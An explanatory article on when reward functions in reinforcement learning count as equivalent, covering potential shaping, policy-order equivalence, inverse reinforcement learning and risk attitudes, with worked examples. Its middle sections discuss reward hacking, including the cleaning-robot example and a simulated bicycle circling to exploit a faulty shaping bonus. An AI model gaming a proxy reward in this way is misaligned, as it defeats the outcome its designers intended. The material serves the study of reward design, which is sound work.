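# What policy-invariant reward equivalence fails to capture about values

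## Reward functions, optimal policies and when two rewards count as equivalent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A reward function determines the reward by assigning a number to each step the program takes in its environment. Engineers write reward functions by hand, or estimate them from human behaviour, to express what the program should pursue. For the same reason, a reward function often serves as the formal model of an agent's values, in the everyday sense of what it cares about.

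Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward, for instance, does not change which course of action is best. Theorists therefore sort reward functions into classes of equivalents, and the most familiar rule for doing so is policy invariance. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, and two rewards are equivalent under policy invariance if they have the same optimal policies. This criterion grew out of work on speeding up learning, where an engineer wants to add hints to a reward without changing what the program finally learns to do. It is less clear that it also sorts rewards by the values they express. Skalse and Abate (2024) remark in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a person can have several reasons for the same action, so behaviour alone often fits more than one explanation.

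### The model and an example

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the dynamics τ, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The dynamics give the probability of each next state s' once the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s') to each such transition. A trajectory ξ is a path s0, a0, s1, a1, and so on, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

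G(ξ) = R(s0, a0, s1) + γ R(s1, a1, s2) + γ² R(s2, a2, s3) + …

A policy π specifies what the agent does in each state, possibly with some randomness. Its policy value J(π) is the expected return from the start.

Suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot with one parcel. It can take the road, which always ends in a delivery and earns 6, or go to the river, which earns 0. At the river it can cross or dump the parcel. Crossing succeeds with probability 0.8 and earns 15; otherwise the parcel falls into the water and the reward is −10. Dumping the parcel always loses it and also earns −10. "Delivered" and "lost" are terminal states, where the robot stays and every further reward is 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

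The road has a policy value of 6. Crossing the river has an expected reward of 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10, which is discounted because it arrives one step later, so going to the river and crossing has a policy value of 9. Going to the river and dumping the parcel has a policy value of −9, so the best plan is to go to the river and cross.

A policy is optimal if, in every state, it takes only actions with the highest expected return. This is slightly stricter than requiring a policy to maximize J. Suppose the road gave a return of 12. A robot that took the road, but would dump the parcel if it were ever at the river, would still achieve the maximum policy value of 12 because it never reaches the river, but its policy would not be optimal in the strict sense. Skalse and Abate use the strict sense in their theorems and assume that the agent can reach every state under some policy.

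A second reward function for the same robot gives 1 for any attempt to cross the river, whatever happens to the parcel, and 0 for everything else. The only optimal policy is again to go to the river and cross. But the designer of the first reward seems to want parcels delivered, while the designer of the second seems to want rivers crossed. If two rewards make the same policies optimal, do they express the same value?

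### Four ways to change a reward

An answer needs some vocabulary for how two rewards can differ while the best behaviour stays put. Four changes of reward cover the ground.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by one constant greater than zero.

A potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition from s to s', where γ is the discount factor.

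*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) introduced S'-redistribution, which moves reward among the possible next states while keeping the expected reward of every state and action the same. In the example, a crossing could give a reward of 10 whether or not the parcel survives, since the average was already 10. The definition also permits any change to the reward of a transition that has probability zero. This freedom exists only because R depends on the next state. In a single environment, replacing R(s, a, s') with its average, R(s, a), would leave the value of every policy unchanged, but that average is correct for only one set of dynamics.

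An optimality-preserving transformation is any change that leaves the set of optimal actions in every state as it was, for given dynamics and discount factor. The formal condition is that some function ψ of states satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s') + γψ(s')] ≤ ψ(s),

where the average runs over next states s', with equality exactly when action a was optimal in s under the old reward R₁. In practice this works as a recipe. Choose a number ψ(s) for each state, as the new best expected return from there. Set the new rewards so that each previously optimal action yields exactly that number in expectation, and let every other action fall short by as much or as little as one likes. The river-crossing reward fits the recipe, with ψ equal to 0.9 at the depot, 1 at the river and 0 in the terminal states.

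The table applies each change to the robot. The shaped column uses a potential of 4 at the depot, 10 at the river and 0 in both terminal states.

| | Original | Scaled by 2 | Shaped | Redistributed | River-crossing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, road, delivered | 6 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Depot to river | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| River, cross, delivered | 15 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| River, cross, lost | −10 | −20 | −20 | 10 | 1 |
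| River, dump, lost | −10 | −20 | −20 | −10 | 0 |
| **Policy value:** road | 6 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| **Policy value:** river, then cross | 9 | 18 | 5 | 9 | 0.9 |
| **Policy value:** river, then dump | −9 | −18 | −13 | −9 | 0 |

The first three changes are special cases of the fourth. They also keep the three plans in their original order, whereas the river-crossing reward makes taking the road and dumping the parcel equally good.

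### Why shaping leaves the best policy alone

In the shaped column every policy value is exactly 4 lower than in the original, and 4 is the potential of the depot. This holds in general, and the reason is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Write G' for the return under the shaped reward. Over the first T steps of a trajectory,

G' = G + [γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(sT) − Φ(s(T−1))].

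The term γΦ(s1) from the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s1) from the second, γ²Φ(s2) cancels against the third, and so on down the line. What survives is

G' = G + γ^T Φ(sT) − Φ(s0).

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the middle term goes to zero as T grows, and the shaped return is G − Φ(s0). The agent can't influence its starting state, so shaping shifts the return of every trajectory from s0 by the same amount. This argument doesn't depend on the dynamics, but the terms cancel only if the γ in the shaping term matches the γ in the return.

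For tasks that end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the condition that the leftover term must not depend on the agent's actions. The usual way to meet this condition is to set Φ to zero at every terminal state. Suppose instead that every state in the robot example, including the terminal ones, has a potential of 100. Shaping then adds 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 to the reward at each step. If this continues forever after the parcel's fate is settled, every return drops by 100 and the ranking of plans stays the same. (Adding a constant to all rewards is thus a special case of shaping.) If it stops when the task ends, the leftover term is 90 for the road, which takes one step, and 81 for the river, which takes two. The road's return becomes 6 − 100 + 90 = −4 and the river's becomes 9 − 100 + 81 = −10, so the road is now the better plan.

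When there is no discounting, the proof also needs an absorbing end state, zero potential there, and a guarantee that every policy eventually reaches it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, sets out these conditions and adds that the shift by Φ(s) holds for every policy, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones. The slides also consider using the highest expected return obtainable from each state as the potential, which for the robot is 9 at the depot and 10 at the river. After this shaping, going to the river earns 0, crossing earns 0 on average, taking the road earns −3 and dumping the parcel earns −20. This reward makes learning easy because every mistake brings an immediate penalty. It looks like a list of forbidden moves, but it has the same optimal policy as the delivery reward it was derived from.

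### What Ng, Harada and Russell proved

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential shaping, like positive scaling, preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that any other transformation may lead to suboptimal policies without further assumptions about the MDP.

They were concerned with faulty hints, and Klassen's slides give an example. A bicycle loses 1 for each move and earns 100 at the goal, without discounting. An engineer who wants it to learn faster adds a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction. One move forward now earns 2 and one move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 per round trip and can earn more by going back and forth indefinitely than by finishing. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a similar problem occurred. Their simulated bicycle, rewarded for progress and not punished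 for retreat, rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. A potential that rises by 3 at each stage of the route removes the fault, because the bicycle then loses the 3 it gained by moving forward whenever it moves back.

Conversely, shaping terms are the only ones an engineer can add to a reward and be sure of preserving the optimal policies without knowing either the dynamics or the reward itself. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) helps explain why. It defines a reward term as conservative if it has the same total along any two infinite trajectories from the same starting state, by analogy with a force field such as gravity, in which the energy needed for a journey depends only on its end points. It proves that the conservative terms are exactly the shaping terms with a bounded potential. So if a term F is anything else, there are two paths from one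 state on which F adds up to different totals. Roughly speaking, if the agent has to choose between those two paths, and the original reward favours the one with the lower F total by less than the difference between the totals, adding F reverses the choice.

The converse rules out non-shaping terms only when the same term must preserve the optimal policies for every reward, so it allows changes that depend on the reward at hand. Positive scaling is one such change. Doubling R means adding R, which is seldom a shaping term. This leaves R's optimal policies unchanged, but adding the same term to a different reward could easily change which policies are optimal.

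Engineers usually know something about the dynamics. In a grid of squares, for example, nobody expects the agent to jump from one corner to the opposite one. The 1999 proof assumed complete ignorance, with every transition possible. Jenner and colleagues show that a little knowledge often does not make more additive terms safe. They suppose that the engineer can list which transitions are possible but knows nothing about their probabilities. Shaping is then still the only safe additive term, provided that wherever two different next states are possible, different actions could lead to them. An engineer who knows that the world is a grid and is unsure only about walls and noise is in this position.

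### Two meanings of "policy-invariant"

The phrase "same optimal policies" can refer to one environment or to all of them, and writers often switch between the two meanings. Jenner and colleagues call an added reward term "optimality-preserving" if it does not change the optimal policies in any environment compatible with what the engineer knows, whatever the original reward. Skalse and Abate use the same label for transformations that need to preserve optimal policies only for one set of dynamics and one discount factor.

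Many more rewards are equivalent in a single environment than under all dynamics. In the single environment, the delivery reward is equivalent to both the river-crossing reward and the redistributed reward in the table, which gives 10 for a crossing regardless of outcome. Neither equivalence holds in general if the dynamics change. If crossings succeeded only half the time, the crossing policy would have a value of 2.25 under the delivery reward, making the road best, but it would still have a value of 9 under the redistributed reward. Shaping and scaling preserve equivalence under all dynamics at a fixed discount factor, and the 1999 converse suggests that no other transformation is likely to do so for rewards in general.

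Anyone who cites the theorem as a reason to treat two rewards as the same objective should therefore check whether the rewards differ by shaping or only have the same optimal policies in a particular environment. The latter is much weaker evidence that the rewards are closely related.

### Same optimal policies, or the same order of policies

Within a single environment, two rewards can be equivalent in two senses. They are optimal-policy equivalent if they have the same set of optimal policies for given dynamics and a given discount factor. They are policy-order equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order by value, which implies optimal-policy equivalence. The delivery reward and the river-crossing reward satisfy only optimal-policy equivalence.

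Both relations have exact characterisations. Skalse and colleagues proved, and Skalse and Abate restate, that two rewards are optimal-policy equivalent if and only if they differ by an optimality-preserving transformation. This theorem comes close to restating the definition of optimal-policy equivalence, because the condition on ψ is the standard equation for the highest expected return under the new reward, so ψ must equal that return. It does show how much freedom remains, since any choice of ψ is allowed and non-optimal actions can fall short of the optimum by any amount.

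Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. These changes preserve the ranking because scaling multiplies every policy's J by the same positive number, shaping subtracts the average starting potential from every J, and S'-redistribution leaves J unchanged.

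The harder part of the proof is showing that only scaling, potential shaping, S'-redistribution and their combinations preserve the ordering of policies. A policy's value J is a weighted sum of rewards. The weights, called the policy's occupancy measure, are the discounted expected number of times the policy makes each transition. J is linear in these weights, so if two reward functions put all the policies in the same order, their values must satisfy J₂ = aJ₁ + b with a > 0. Scaling accounts for a, and a suitable potential at the starting states accounts for b. The remaining changes leave every policy's value the same, and counting dimensions shows that every such change is a combination of shaping and S'-redistribution.

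In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, for example, a reward function consists of 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers. Shaping can change it in 10 independent directions, one per state, and S'-redistribution can change it in 10 × 4 × 9 = 360. The two families share only the zero change, so together they cover 370 of the 400 directions, none of which affect how the reward ranks policies. The ranking depends on the remaining 30, and only on the proportions among them, because multiplying the reward by a positive constant also preserves the ranking.

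Optimal-policy equivalence is looser still. If each state has a single best action, a small enough change to the reward in any of the 400 directions leaves all the best actions in place. But an added term that must preserve the optimal policies for any reward under all dynamics can come only from the 10 shaping directions.

Some equivalence relations are stricter than policy order. One based on lotteries over whole trajectories would mostly exclude S'-redistribution, which policy order permits. There are also distances that measure how much two rewards differ.

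### Why the idea is useful

These equivalences matter mainly because people often cannot write down the reward they have in mind for a complicated task. One remedy is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, but no amount of behaviour determines a single reward. An observer who assumes the robot acts optimally cannot tell the delivery reward from the river-crossing reward, even after watching it cross the river a thousand times.

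Data that fit more than one reward can still be good enough to learn from. Skalse and colleagues propose judging this ambiguity by what the reward will be used for. Let f be the function that turns a reward into the data an observer would see, and g the function that turns a reward into what the user needs, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), because the user then gets the same result whichever of the indistinguishable rewards the learning method settles on.

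With this test, different models of the observed agent give different guarantees. If the agent is optimal, its behaviour determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations. That is enough to compute an optimal policy for the same environment, but not, in general, to recover the order of all policies. Skalse and Abate show that the only environments where this never fails have a single state and two actions. Another common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the agent makes mistakes and that a mistake becomes exponentially rarer as the reward it loses grows. Such an agent's behaviour gives more information about the reward. Under the delivery reward, the robot loses 20 by dumping the parcel at the river and only 3 by taking the road, so it would make the first error far less often. Under the river-crossing reward, both errors lose about the same amount and would be about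 equally common. Perfect data from such an agent determine the reward up to shaping and S'-redistribution, both of which preserve the policy order.

These guarantees are sound, but they assume that the model of the agent's behaviour is correct and that the learned reward is used only in the environment it came from. They also depend on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish two reasons for inferring a reward. One is imitation, where a reward that reproduces the behaviour is good enough whether or not it matches the demonstrator's intentions. The other is to find out what the demonstrator wants. Someone who needs a second robot for the same depot and river can use either reward from the example and lose nothing. But if they want to know whether the robot's owner cares about parcels, they learn very little from the fact that both rewards make crossing optimal.

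## Different rankings of the policies that are not optimal

Two rewards can make the same policy optimal and still rank the other policies in very different orders. Suppose an agent in a single state repeatedly chooses among actions x, y and z. The table gives two rewards for this choice. Its last two columns describe an agent that follows the softmax rule behind Boltzmann rationality, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(β × reward). The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high β it almost always takes the best action. The table uses β = 1.

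| Action | Reward A | Reward B | Frequency with reward A | Frequency with reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| y | 0.9 | −10 | 47.5% | 0.0009% |
| z | −10 | 0.9 | 0.0009% | 47.5% |

Both rewards make x the best action. If x is unavailable, an agent with reward A chooses y, while an agent with reward B chooses z. Each choice earns −10 under the other reward.

The difference matters even while x is available. The softmax agent with reward A chooses y about 47% of the time, because y is nearly as good as x under A. It earns an average of 0.95 per choice under A, but −4.2 under B. An agent that chose at random would earn −2.7 under B, so judged by B, an agent half-trained on A is worse than an untrained one. The softmax agent's average under B is positive only when β exceeds 23.

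### How much freedom remains below the optimum

The example is typical, since Skalse and Abate found only one kind of environment, with one state and two actions, in which the optimal policies always determine the order of all the policies. A policy there is just the probability of choosing the better action, and a higher probability is always better. With a third action, the order also depends on how bad y is compared with z, and with a second state, it depends on how bad a mistake in one state is compared with a mistake in the other. Optimal behaviour gives no evidence about either comparison, because an optimal agent makes no mistakes.

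Ties between optimal options can reveal how the other policies rank. If an agent's behaviour shows that x and y are both optimal, and z is the only other option, then policies get worse as the probability of z rises. Skalse and Abate regard such cases as marginal.

In the ordinary case, the optimality-preserving transformation can change the shortfall of each non-optimal action to any positive number. The shortfall is the return an agent gives up by taking that action once and behaving optimally afterwards. Under reward A the shortfalls of y and z are 0.1 and 11, and under reward B they are 11 and 0.1, but the transformation also allows a thousandth and a million. In the environment with 10 states and 4 actions, if each state has a single best action, the 30 numbers that determine the policy order are these shortfalls, and optimal behaviour shows only that they are all positive.

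For any given pair of rewards with the same optimal policies, a small enough loss under one guarantees a small loss under the other. In the example, a policy's loss under B is at most 110 times its loss under A. But the factor varies between pairs and can be any size, so someone who knows only that two rewards share their optimal policies does not know what it is.

### When the lower ranks matter

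If an agent optimises perfectly and nothing ever blocks its best action, the ranking of the policies that are not optimal has no effect on what it does. But reinforcement learning algorithms often are not guaranteed to find the best policy, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies.

A reward that ranks every policy correctly may still not be enough for a learner that stops early. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's judgements and then train a language model to score highly on it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the true reward rises only slowly if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model produces at the start. This can happen however accurately the reward model ranks the answers. Dividing every reward by 100 leaves the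 order of policies unchanged but makes the variance of the scores 10,000 times smaller. Two rewards that rank policies identically can therefore produce different language models after the same amount of training, although the difference is in the speed of learning, not the goal.

The order of the policies that are not optimal also matters when some options are blocked. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that cleans a house. Suppose its owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, but for simplicity gives the robot a reward of 1 per room. Cleaning all three rooms is best under both rewards. But if the robot has time only for the kitchen, or for the attic and the bedroom together, it will choose the attic and the bedroom, which earn 2 instead of 1. The owner would have preferred the kitchen,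 by 3 to 2.5. If the kitchen had been worth only 2 to the owner, the simpler reward would never have ranked a worse set of rooms above a better one. Rewards that put all policies in the same order avoid the problem, because blocking some policies doesn't change the order of the rest.

Finally, people who want to prevent mistakes need to know how bad each mistake is. Under the delivery reward, it is worth spending up to six times as much to stop the robot from dumping the parcel as to stop it from taking the road, whereas under the river-crossing reward the two mistakes are equally bad.

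### Reward hacking

The cleaning robot is a small example of reward hacking, in which an agent does better on an imperfect reward and worse on the one its designers intended. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if changing the policy can raise its value under one reward while lowering it under the other. Unhackable rewards can still rank policies differently, because two policies may have equal value under only one of the rewards.

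However, the 2022 paper proves that if two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies, then either they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. If two rewards have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently, neither can give every policy the same value, because every policy would then be optimal under both and the rankings would match. So some change of policy is an improvement under one reward and a deterioration under the other.

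The theorem holds because the occupancy measures of all policies fill a solid region and policy value is linear in these measures. Each reward therefore has a direction in which value increases fastest, and this direction is the same everywhere in the region. If two rewards have different directions, some step from an interior point raises value under one and lowers it under the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the theorem more generally, by comparing how the two values change with small adjustments to the policy. It shows that the two rewards can rank even neighbouring policies in opposite orders, so a learning algorithm that improves its policy in small steps can run into this disagreement.

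The theorem still holds if we consider only good policies, because it applies to any set of policies that has volume, including all those within some margin of the best, however small the margin. Take the policies that earn at least 0.99 under reward A. One of them chooses y 5% of the time and x otherwise, and earns 0.995. Another chooses z 0.08% of the time and x otherwise, and earns 0.991. Under B, occasionally choosing y lowers the average reward to 0.45, while occasionally choosing z barely lowers it.

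Skalse and colleagues found that for any reward and almost any finite set of policies, another reward ranks the policies differently without ever contradicting the first. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition, that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. If they do, any reward that distinguishes the policies at all ranks them either in one order or in its exact reverse.

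The delivery robot's three plans show both results. The river-crossing reward ties the road with dumping but otherwise keeps the delivery reward's order, so the two rewards never rank any two of these plans in opposite orders. But suppose the robot goes to the river and tosses a coin to decide between crossing and dumping. This policy is worse than taking the road under the delivery reward (a value of 0 versus 6) but better under the river-crossing reward (0.45 versus 0). Learning algorithms usually go through random policies like this one before they reach a good policy.

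The authors concede that their definition is arguably too strict. One pair of policies is enough to make two rewards hackable, even if the loss is tiny and no learner is likely to meet that pair. Hackable rewards need not lead to hacking in practice: in experiments by Pan and colleagues, which the paper cites, optimising a deliberately imperfect reward led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings. An engineer who wants to know the probability and size of a loss needs more than this theorem. It is better suited to determining whether two rewards evaluate policies alike, because even one rare disagreement shows that they don't.

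### What noisy behaviour reveals

The main reply to the results above is that the pattern of an agent's mistakes gives information about its reward that perfect behaviour does not. For example, an observer can tell reward A from reward B after only a handful of a softmax agent's choices, because the agent often chooses y under A and z under B.

With several states, a Boltzmann-rational agent applies the softmax rule to each action's expected return, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. A maximum-entropy agent instead maximises its return plus a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of its choices. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 that a maximum-entropy agent's policy gives just as much information about the reward as a Boltzmann-rational agent's, so it also determines the full ranking of policies.

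For the maximum-entropy model there is an explicit formula. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, show that the rewards compatible with a policy π are exactly those of the form

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + f(s) − γ E[f(s')],

where the temperature λ is the weight on the entropy bonus and f can be any function of states. An observer can calculate the first term from the agent's behaviour. The other two are potential shaping with the potential −f, averaged over the next state. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a matching result for tasks with a fixed number of steps: each choice of f yields exactly one reward, and f is then the highest value the agent can achieve from each state, including the entropy bonus. Belomestny and colleagues select a single reward from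 the family by a least-squares rule, but they present this as a choice of representative and not as a discovery of the true reward.

The formula is easy to check on the softmax agent with reward A, since the two models are the same when there is only one state. The natural logarithms of its three choice probabilities are −0.644, −0.744 and −11.644. Adding 1.644 to each gives 1, 0.9 and −10, which is reward A. The agent's behaviour determines how far the other two rewards fall below the highest, by 0.1 and 11, but it doesn't determine the constant.

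This takes a lot of data, however, because the agent chooses z only about once in 114,000 choices. If z had a reward of −12 instead of −10, the agent would choose it about once in 840,000. The rewards of the worst actions may matter most, but they have to be inferred from the rarest observations.

Recent guarantees about learning speed do not remove this difficulty. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the identification results to very general state and action spaces. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they also prove that the squared error of the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But their measure of error gives little weight to features that hardly affect the demonstrator's behaviour. Suppose the demonstrator is the softmax agent with reward A, and the learner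 estimates one number per action. An estimate that gets x and y right but gives z a reward of 1.5 has an error of only about 0.001 by this measure. The best policy under that estimate is to choose z every time, which loses 11 per choice under the true reward. The error bound alone does not rule out this mistake, although standard fitting methods are unlikely to make it because they estimate a low reward for an action that never appears in the data.

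### When the noise model is wrong

The formula also requires the observer to know the temperature λ, as Belomestny and colleagues assume. An agent with twice the reward and twice the temperature behaves in exactly the same way, so an observer who doesn't know λ cannot determine the scale of the reward, or tell strong preferences at a high temperature from weak preferences at a low one. This problem is not limited to softmax. Skalse and Abate prove that if an agent's behaviour changes continuously with its reward but does not respond to scaling, it must be the same for all rewards, because one could shrink any reward almost to zero without changing the behaviour.

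An unknown scale doesn't change the order of the policies. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that, for both noise models, a wrong temperature is the only error guaranteed to preserve this order. The temperature may depend on the agent's reward, but it must be the same in every state. Suppose a pharmacist repeatedly chooses between two options, and picks the worse one 1% of the time in the morning and 10% of the time in the evening. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout will infer that the morning mistake loses ln 99, or about 4.6, in reward and the evening mistake ln 9, or about 2.2. But if the pharmacist is tired in the evening and β is then only a quarter as large, the evening mistake really loses about 8.8, so the observer has ranked the two mistakes in the wrong order.

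The observer still gets the pharmacist's best policy right. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality recovers the correct optimal policies as long as the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the optimal ones most often. Maximum-entropy agents can violate the second condition. Suppose such an agent can end its task at once for a reward of 1, or enter a room where each of ten actions earns 0.5 and ends the task. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering the room is worth 0.45, so stopping at once is optimal. But if λ is 1, choosing at random among the ten actions adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the value of being in the room. Entering is then worth about 2.5 to the agent, and it enters about 82% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would wrongly conclude that entering is better.

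Small errors in the observed policy can matter too. Dividing reward A by 1,000 makes the softmax agent choose x, y and z with probabilities of 33.5%, 33.5% and 33.1%. Reversing the sign of every reward then changes the probabilities to 33.2%, 33.2% and 33.6%. The two reward functions rank policies in exactly opposite orders, but no probability differs by more than half a percentage point. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous model of behaviour has this weakness. They add that their proof concerns only rewards very close to zero, which an observer could exclude by assuming a minimum size. That assumption again requires some knowledge of the temperature, since a small reward and a high temperature produce the same near-random behaviour.

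Some wrong models of human preferences still lead to a correct ranking of policies. When developers fit a reward to people's comparisons of two stretches of behaviour, they usually assume that people favour the stretch with more reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) argues that regret, meaning how far each stretch departs from the best decisions, is a better model. If people do judge by regret, a method built on the usual assumption learns how far each action falls short of the best one and treats that as the reward. For the delivery robot, it would in effect learn the shaped reward that penalises every mistake immediately. If the method learned that reward exactly, the reward would still rank every policy correctly in that environment.

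If an observer tries to learn the noise model from the same behaviour as the reward, an observer with a bias towards simple explanations always has degenerate solutions available. Armstrong and Mindermann showed this in 2018, and Skalse and Abate cite their work.

A noise model can fit the data perfectly without showing what the noise represents. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, compares the maximum-entropy model with one that econometricians use. In the econometric model, the agent always takes the action that is best for it at the time, but random shocks that the observer cannot see change each action's reward on each occasion. Kang proves that, for a standard distribution of shocks and an entropy weight of 1, the two models predict the same choices in every state, so no amount of data on states and actions can tell them apart.

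In the three-action example, both models also make the same predictions as the softmax model of mistakes. If the agent with reward A chooses y by mistake, it averages 0.95 per choice, and making it choose x every time would raise that to 1. If it chooses y in response to shocks, it never makes a mistake and averages 1.64 per choice with the shocks included, so making it always choose x would lower its average to 1.

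## Different attitudes to risk

A model can represent an agent's attitude to risk in two ways. If the agent maximises expected return, its attitude lies in the spacing of the rewards, meaning how much better one outcome is than another. Rewards with the same optimal policies can differ in this spacing. The agent can instead apply a risk measure, which scores the distribution of returns by more than its average, for example by its worst outcomes. Even rewards that rank all policies the same way by expected return can then lead to different choices.

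In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe a choice between a certain $900,000 and an even chance of $2,000,000 or nothing. The gamble is worth $1,000,000 on average, but most people would take the certain sum. One reason is that $2,000,000 is better than $900,000 but less than twice as good. On this account, people maximise their average benefit rather than the average number of dollars they receive.

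### Risk attitude in the spacing of the rewards

Suppose an agent makes a single choice among three outcomes. One reward function assigns the outcomes 10, 9 and 0, and another assigns them 10, 1 and 0. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, so the first outcome is optimal under either. But if the agent can get the best outcome only through a gamble that is equally likely to produce the worst, the two rewards lead to different choices. The gamble has an expected reward of 5 under both, so an agent with the first reward takes the middle outcome, worth 9, while an agent with the second gambles because the middle outcome is worth only 1.

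Von Neumann and Morgenstern built their theory of utility on choices like this. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2023) sets out its four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out cycles. Independence requires that if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, the agent is indifferent between B and some mixture of A and C. An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except that one can add a constant to it or multiply it by a positive number.

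Continuity lets us derive utilities from an agent's preferences over lotteries. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 10, a middle outcome has utility 9 when the agent is indifferent between it and a lottery with a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst. If the agent is instead indifferent when the chance of the best outcome is 10%, the middle outcome has utility 1. The spacing between utilities therefore depends on which lotteries the agent would accept. Any increasing transformation of the utilities preserves the order of outcomes that are certain, but only adding constants and multiplying by positive numbers preserve the order of all lotteries.

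So questions about outcomes that are sure to happen can't reveal the spacing in this example. Skalse and colleagues find that when a person compares trajectories without ever making a mistake, the comparisons give only ordinal information, which is not enough to compute an optimal policy in a stochastic environment. Noisy comparisons can reveal more. If the person follows the softmax rule with β = 1, they pick the best outcome over the middle one 73% of the time under the first reward and 99.99% of the time under the second. As with noisy behaviour, the observer can infer the spacing from this difference only if they know the form of the noise.

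Longer trajectories can reveal the spacing without noise or gambles, provided that outcomes can occur more than once. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, getting the middle outcome twice has a return of 17.1 under the first reward and 1.9 under the second. Getting the best outcome and then the worst has a return of 10 under both, so the two rewards order these trajectories differently. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if γ is at least 0.5 and two rewards put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Conceivable trajectories are all sequences of states and actions, including those that the dynamics make impossible. In a particular environment, the comparisons that would determine the spacing may all involve impossible sequences.

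Optimal-policy equivalence misses the difference in spacing, but policy-order equivalence detects it even in an environment without chance events, because policies can randomise. A policy that tosses a coin between the best and worst outcomes has a value of 5 under both rewards, while a policy that always picks the middle outcome has a value of 9 under one and 1 under the other. The two rewards therefore rank these policies in opposite orders.

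### Risk measures applied to the return

An agent that cares about spread maximises something other than expected return. Three objectives are common:

- An expected-utility agent maximises E[f(G)], where f is an increasing function of the return. If f is concave, meaning that it flattens out as returns rise, the agent is averse to risk and will give up some average return for less spread.
- Exponential utility is the special case f(G) = −exp(−αG), where the coefficient α > 0 measures risk aversion. It is often easier to work with the certainty equivalent, −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αG)], which is the sure return that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble.
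- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level τ is the mean of the worst fraction τ of returns. At τ = 0.1 the agent looks only at the worst tenth, and at τ = 1 it maximises expected return.

No utility function reproduces CVaR, because CVaR violates the independence axiom. At τ = 0.5, CVaR is the average of the worst half of returns, so a sure return of 1 scores 1, an even chance of 0 or 10 scores 0, and the agent prefers the sure return. The preference reverses if a coin is tossed first, with heads paying 20 whichever option the agent has picked and tails giving the chosen option. The worst half of the first option is still a return of 1, but the worst half of the second is now 0 and 10 in equal parts, which scores 5. The independence axiom requires the preference to stay the same, because the coin toss changes both options in the same way.

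In the next example, two reward functions give a gamble the same average reward but a different spread. The agent can take a safe action, which gives a reward of 1, or the gamble, which leads to one of two states with equal probability. Either choice ends the task. The steady reward function gives 2 for the gamble in either state, while the volatile one gives 14 in one state and −10 in the other.

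| | Safe action | Gamble, steady reward | Gamble, volatile reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected utility, −exp(−0.1G) | −0.90 | −0.82 | −1.48 |
| Certainty equivalent | 1 | 2 | −3.9 |
| CVaR at τ = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −10 |

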